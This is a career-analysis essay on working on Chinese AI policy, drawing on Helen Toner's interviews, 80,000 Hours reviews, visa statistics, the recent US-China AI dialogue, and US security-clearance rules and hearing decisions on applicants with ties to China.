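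80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because four conditions must all hold. The person must be in a position to influence key decisions and have the judgement to influence them well. AI must have very large benefits or dangers, and coordination between the countries must be possible but not likely to happen anyway. If each condition had a 60% chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 13% of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to some people, because the impact could be very large in those cases and knowledge of China is useful in other jobs. It also warns that a safety researcher at a Chinese company might just speed up the technology.

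### Does America still attract the talent?

Knowledge of a country goes out of date, and readers can use Toner's 2019 interview to check how quickly. One of her firmest judgements was that China wouldn't overtake the United States in attracting AI researchers. Part of her evidence was that two friends studying machine learning at Tsinghua in Beijing took it for granted that American companies offered by far the best internships. She couldn't see China becoming a hub for people from other countries without "massive political change". But her confidence in the United States depended on it keeping its strengths, including political freedom.

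American policy has since made that condition less secure. The United States issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). The number of Chinese students in the country peaked at 372,532 in 2019–20 and had fallen to 254,458 by 2025–26. Childs reported that the number of new students from all countries fell by 18% in 2025–26. Associated Press' *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (2026) discusses the decline alongside the Trump administration's crackdown on immigration.

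In her 2025 interview, Toner said that measures deterring skilled immigrants and cuts to science funding were among the most damaging things the administration had done to American competitiveness. She attributed them more to factions pursuing separate aims than to any strategy.

Still, her prediction hasn't failed. The student figures cover every subject, and the number of foreign doctoral students, the group closest to AI researchers, rose by 3% in 2025–26. China launched a visa for foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025, but that doesn't show that many people want it. The anecdote has aged worst. Tsinghua's students can now apply to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies building advanced models, and what students said about internships in 2018 doesn't show what they would say today.

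### Is there a race?

Toner also reported in 2019 that people in China talked very little about an AI race. The discussion she came across was about how to profit from the technology. She cautioned that this described public messaging, which is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and she had no doubt that the Chinese government was making a bigger push on AI than the US government. She also thought Americans relied too much on comparisons with the Cold War. The Soviet Union wanted to spread its ideology, whereas the Chinese Communist Party's main concern was stability and control at home, and she guessed that this would leave it less attention for the rest of the world.

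Her view in 2025 was similar. She agreed that the two countries were competing, but didn't think they were clearly racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A race implies a finish line, and she didn't think it was obvious that whoever reached AGI slightly earlier would win everything. A few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were betting on ever larger models, but she saw little sign that China's leaders expected AGI soon.

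This judgement has held up better than most, though it now leaves more out. In 2019 Toner argued that nobody could confine AI research to one country. By 2025 the main fight was over advanced chips, which are much easier to control than research papers. She said that American export limits had made it very hard for Chinese companies to get enough computing power. Chinese officials have also started to discuss dangers that barely came up in her first interview. 80,000 Hours notes that China's 2025 AI governance framework acknowledges the risk of losing human control over AI.

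Toner's statement in September 2025 that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all" went out of date within a year. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

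The talks should increase demand for people who know both AI and China, and the Geneva meeting suggests that each side needs them. But government talks directly employ very few people and can stop suddenly. Toner recalled that China suspended nearly all talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American diplomats are also wary. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, but Toner said the consensus is that the theft resumed within months.

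Anyone who starts learning Chinese now and follows Toner's advice will need two or three years to become useful, and nobody knows whether the US and Chinese governments will still be talking then. It would be safer to choose a subject that governments will need to understand whether relations are friendly or hostile, such as China's chip industry or the way its military buys AI.

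## What time in China can cost: clearances, contacts and visas

People who live in China learn things that the US government needs to know, but living there can make it harder for them to get the security clearance required to see classified information. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Toner called it a shame that many of the people who work on China every day in Washington have spent little or no time there. She said they don't go there for work because planning a trip "causes a massive headache with clearances".

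Toner hoped to become a US citizen, and she expected her nine months in Beijing to be a bigger obstacle to a future security clearance than her Australian background.

### Toner's advice about contacts

As Toner understood it, one of the biggest concerns in a clearance application is whether the applicant has "close and ongoing contacts" with Chinese nationals. She therefore hoped that someone could live in China, stop contacting the people they met there, and explain on the application that they had gone to learn and had no conflict of interest. She believed this had worked for others, but she gave no examples and hadn't been through the process herself.

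Wiblin found the American policy strange. He doubted that someone who grew up in the United States or Australia would come home from a year or two in China ready to spy for the Communist Party, and he thought a lack of experienced China experts was a serious drawback of guarding against it. Toner replied that foreign governments have long recruited Americans as spies, and that people spy for reasons other than ideology. She still guessed that the United States had struck the wrong balance, but said it was very hard to tell without the classified evidence. She was right to be cautious, because outsiders can see that officials lack experience of China but not how many recruitment attempts the rules have stopped.

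Toner's plan also has a drawback that she didn't discuss. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours says it wants to make "a small number of strong connections with experts in China", and such contacts are a large part of why its readers would go. A person who cuts off all their contacts when they leave China keeps the language and the general knowledge but loses the people who could explain what is happening there now.

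### What the rules say

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set the clearance criteria for the executive branch. Ties to China mostly come under Guideline B, one of 13 headings, which covers the risk that a foreign person or government could persuade or pressure someone into giving up secrets. Time spent abroad is not itself a listed concern. Officials should also consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans for classified information, so a friend in China would raise more concern than one in Australia.

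Several things can count against an applicant:

- contact with a relative, friend or colleague who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad, if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation
- ties that could make the applicant want to help a foreign person or country by passing on protected information
- a shared home with anyone, of any citizenship, whose presence creates a similar risk
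- substantial property or business interests abroad
- failure to report a foreign contact when the rules require it

An applicant can answer these concerns by showing that contact is "so casual and infrequent" that it carries little risk, or that their ties to the United States are so deep that the applicant would settle any conflict in its favour. Reporting contacts promptly also helps. Officials are supposed to consider the whole person, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The same rules cover "sensitive" jobs that involve no classified information, so people who avoid classified work may still be screened.

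Toner was therefore right that contacts matter more than the stay itself. The rules don't prohibit having Chinese friends, but deliberately leaving a contact off the form is a separate problem and can lead to a denial even if the friendship was harmless.

### How judges have treated people who lived in China

When the Department of Defense declines to clear a contractor's employee, the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal. The department publishes the decisions without names, and they show which facts matter. But they cover only disputed cases, so they can't show how often people with experience of China get a clearance, and other agencies make their own decisions.

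Harvey (2016), in *ISCR Case No. 12-04461*, cleared an American-born policy analyst who had lived in China for seven years, which is almost exactly what Toner hoped was possible. He had taught English there, earned a master's degree, accepted $8,700 in scholarships from the Chinese government and got to know a Chinese army officer. He still had two Chinese bank accounts holding less than $50 in total. But he had no family in China, had disclosed his contacts, and hadn't communicated with anyone living there since he left in 2010.

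An earlier applicant hadn't cut people off so completely. Ricciardello (2010), in *ISCR Case No. 09-04073*, cleared an American-born linguist who had taught at three Chinese universities and later returned for four months of private tuition. One of his tutors belonged to the Communist Party. He had dated in China, and in the year of the hearing he still exchanged occasional emails with two former colleagues there. He gave the judge a complete list of his Chinese contacts, with the date and type of the last contact for each. He also told the government that one former student read water meters, because he assumed this was a state job. When a stranger in a bookshop café asked whether he had a clearance, he reported her to his company's security manager.

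The linguist's case suggests that Toner's advice was stricter than necessary. Friendships that fade to an occasional email can be acceptable, at least when the applicant is open about them. Both men applied under the 2006 version of the guidelines, but the wording on casual contact has hardly changed.

### Why family is different

Letting contacts lapse works much less well when the contacts are relatives. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the Appeal Board took away a clearance that a judge had granted two months earlier. The applicant had married a Chinese woman in 2012. She had become a US citizen and hadn't been back to China for more than a decade, but her parents still lived there, as did two cousins who had grown up with her like sisters.

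She used to talk to her parents every week or two but had cut this to about once a month, and the judge had called her contact with her family "minimal". The board gave the reduction little weight, because she had made it to help her husband get the clearance and it hadn't changed how she felt about her parents. It also presumed that he shared her sense of obligation to them, although he had no common language with them. The board said his conduct and character were not at issue. But someone with relatives in a country hostile to the United States faces a "very heavy burden", and he hadn't met it.

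Four months later the board took the same view in a case involving Russia, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026). It upheld a judge's decision to deny an engineer a clearance. The engineer had reduced contact with his family in Russia during the clearance process, but the judge gave him little credit for this, despite strong evidence of his loyalty.

These decisions expose a weakness in Toner's advice. Contact that lapsed before anyone applied is better evidence about a relationship than contact that stopped because of the application, which mostly shows that the applicant wants the job. An applicant can really lose touch with a former classmate, but her mother still matters to her even if she calls less often.

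Having family in China doesn't automatically bar someone from a security clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 04-02233*, Bruce (2005) cleared a man born in China whose parents and parents-in-law still lived there, but that decision is more than 20 years old. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, Lynch (2018) denied clearance to a man who had come to the United States in 1985 and been a citizen for two decades. He was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year.

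Current Chinese contacts don't always prevent a clearance either. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (June 2026) cleared a Spanish-born engineering professor who had founded two American companies with Chinese former doctoral students. He had been to China only two or three times, for scientific conferences. One student had since left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30% to 5%. Hale noted that the professor hadn't initiated this cut, so it wasn't an attempt to improve his chances of getting a clearance.

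Even successful applicants can wait a long time. The professor applied in July 2023 and got his answer almost three years later. The policy analyst waited nearly six years, although he could work for a defence contractor in the meantime. For someone who expects the big decisions on AI to come within a few years, a delay like that is a serious drawback, even if they are confident of winning.

### Criticising Beijing

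The US government may worry that a person is too close to China, and the Chinese government may also object to what that person says about China. In the weeks before the 2019 interview, Toner had been posting in support of the Hong Kong protests. Wiblin asked whether the posts could stop her getting a visa or antagonise her contacts in China.

Toner said she thought about how much to censor herself, and that it was probably difficult to express views that both governments would accept. People in her field have to decide how much they want to keep the option of spending time in China and working with Chinese experts. Those who want to do a lot of that will probably have to censor themselves much more. Toner didn't expect this to be a large part of her career. She thought the Communist Party was doing awful things, including running concentration camps in Xinjiang, and that staying silent wouldn't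 gain her enough to justify it, so she would keep posting.

She accepted that this probably hurt her chances of a visa, though she didn't know by how much. China had recently refused to renew the visas of several journalists at major outlets. The application form also had a separate section for journalists, religious workers and employees of non-governmental organisations, and she feared that a job at Georgetown would put her in the last group.

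Toner's choice made sense for her because she could do her job from Washington. A visa also matters less to someone who wants to work in government, since an official with a clearance would rarely travel to China anyway. It matters far more to a scholar who depends on interviews in Beijing. But silence is a professional problem for the scholar as well as a moral one, because a China analyst who avoids the subjects Beijing dislikes gives readers a worse picture of the country.

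### What has changed since 2019

China has since punished whole institutions, so researchers can lose access because of their employer even if they are careful about every public statement. In March 2021, after the European Union, Britain and other Western governments imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, China barred a number of European and British politicians, academics and organisations from travelling to the country or doing business there. In its review of careers in Chinese AI safety and governance, 80,000 Hours notes that the list included the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China.

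American suspicion of ties to China extends beyond clearances. According to the same review, the law firm Nixon Peabody saw investigations of researchers with such ties increase sharply in early 2025. The United States has also placed trade restrictions on several Chinese AI organisations, including Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI. 80,000 Hours warns that working at one of them could make a US clearance harder to get later. This conflicts with its own advice, because the review suggests some of these organisations to people who want to do safety research in China.

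The clearance rules have changed less than the politics around them. The 2016 decision on the policy analyst included a State Department passage about seeking a "positive, cooperative, and comprehensive relationship" with China. The 2026 decision on the man with Chinese in-laws called China "a growing threat". But the judge in the linguist's case already described China as one of the most aggressive collectors of American secrets in 2010, and the "very heavy burden" on people with family there comes from a 2002 ruling.

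### The evidence on the other side

In its review, 80,000 Hours repeats Toner's warning about clearances and adds that it has heard a background in China, "possibly even just visiting", could rule a person out of some Western government jobs. It gives no source for the second claim. Together, the two warnings are weaker evidence than the published cases, in which judges cleared people who had lived in China for years.

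The review also gives three reasons for optimism. The Boren Awards, which fund language and cultural study for people who want federal jobs, list China among their preferred destinations. Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal between 1998 and 2005, became Deputy National Security Adviser in 2019. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it recommends to need a clearance.

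The Boren Awards are the best evidence that studying in China needn't end a government career, since the government is unlikely to pay future employees to do something that would disqualify them. Applicants should check that the programme still funds study in mainland China. Pottinger's career shows only that someone who has lived in China can rise that high. He had been out of China for 14 years when he got the job, and 80,000 Hours itself thinks that people who worked for foreign news organisations will have less trouble than those who worked for bodies tied to the Chinese state.

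### A student planning a year in Beijing

An American student with no family in China should probably go there, even if they want a government job later. The policy analyst stayed seven times as long and still got his clearance.

The student should start a list of contacts in the first week, with names, jobs and dates, because it will be very hard to reconstruct years later. They should also save any messages that might matter, as the linguist did. It would be sensible to avoid business interests in China and to turn down Chinese government money if they can afford to. The department cited the analyst's scholarships against him before the judge decided they carried no obligations. The student doesn't need to avoid making friends. A serious relationship is different, because marrying a Chinese spouse usually means having Chinese in-laws, which would put the student in the position of the man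 who lost his clearance in 2026.

The linguist told his judge that every Chinese school had someone who monitored foreigners, and that foreign teachers were advised not to discuss subjects such as Taiwan. A student can put up with that for a year, but should still have a plan for work that doesn't need a clearance, in case the application takes a long time.

### An American with close family in China

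The outlook is much worse for an American whose parents or siblings live in China. That person may well be the best qualified for the job and speak better Chinese than the student ever will. The guidelines forbid discrimination based on national origin, but a rule about relatives abroad inevitably affects immigrants and their children most. Toner's suspicion that the United States has the balance wrong seems most convincing in these cases.

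They shouldn't stop calling their parents to improve their chances, because it would hurt the family and, as the Appeal Board has made clear, would help their case little. They should consult a lawyer who handles these cases before spending years preparing for a job that requires a clearance. They can still apply, as long as the rest of their career doesn't depend on the outcome. Work on Chinese AI at a think tank would use the same knowledge, and most such jobs don't require a clearance.

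### A researcher who wants only think tank work

A researcher who is sure of staying in think tanks can mostly ignore Toner's advice on letting contacts lapse. Chinese colleagues are an advantage in that job, and think tanks sometimes run unofficial US-China talks that depend on them. Chinese citizens who want to analyse China at an American think tank are an exception. 80,000 Hours suggests that they consider the political climate carefully, even if the job needs no clearance.

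A researcher who works from published papers and procurement records can follow Toner's advice and say what they think. Visas matter more to a researcher who needs to interview Chinese officials. They should ask a prospective employer how often its staff have got visas recently, since the employer's reputation in Beijing may matter as much as their own.

People change their minds, though, and CSET hoped from the start that its fellows would go on to government. A think tank researcher in their twenties should therefore keep the same kind of contact list as the student. This takes a few minutes a month and doesn't require giving up any friends.
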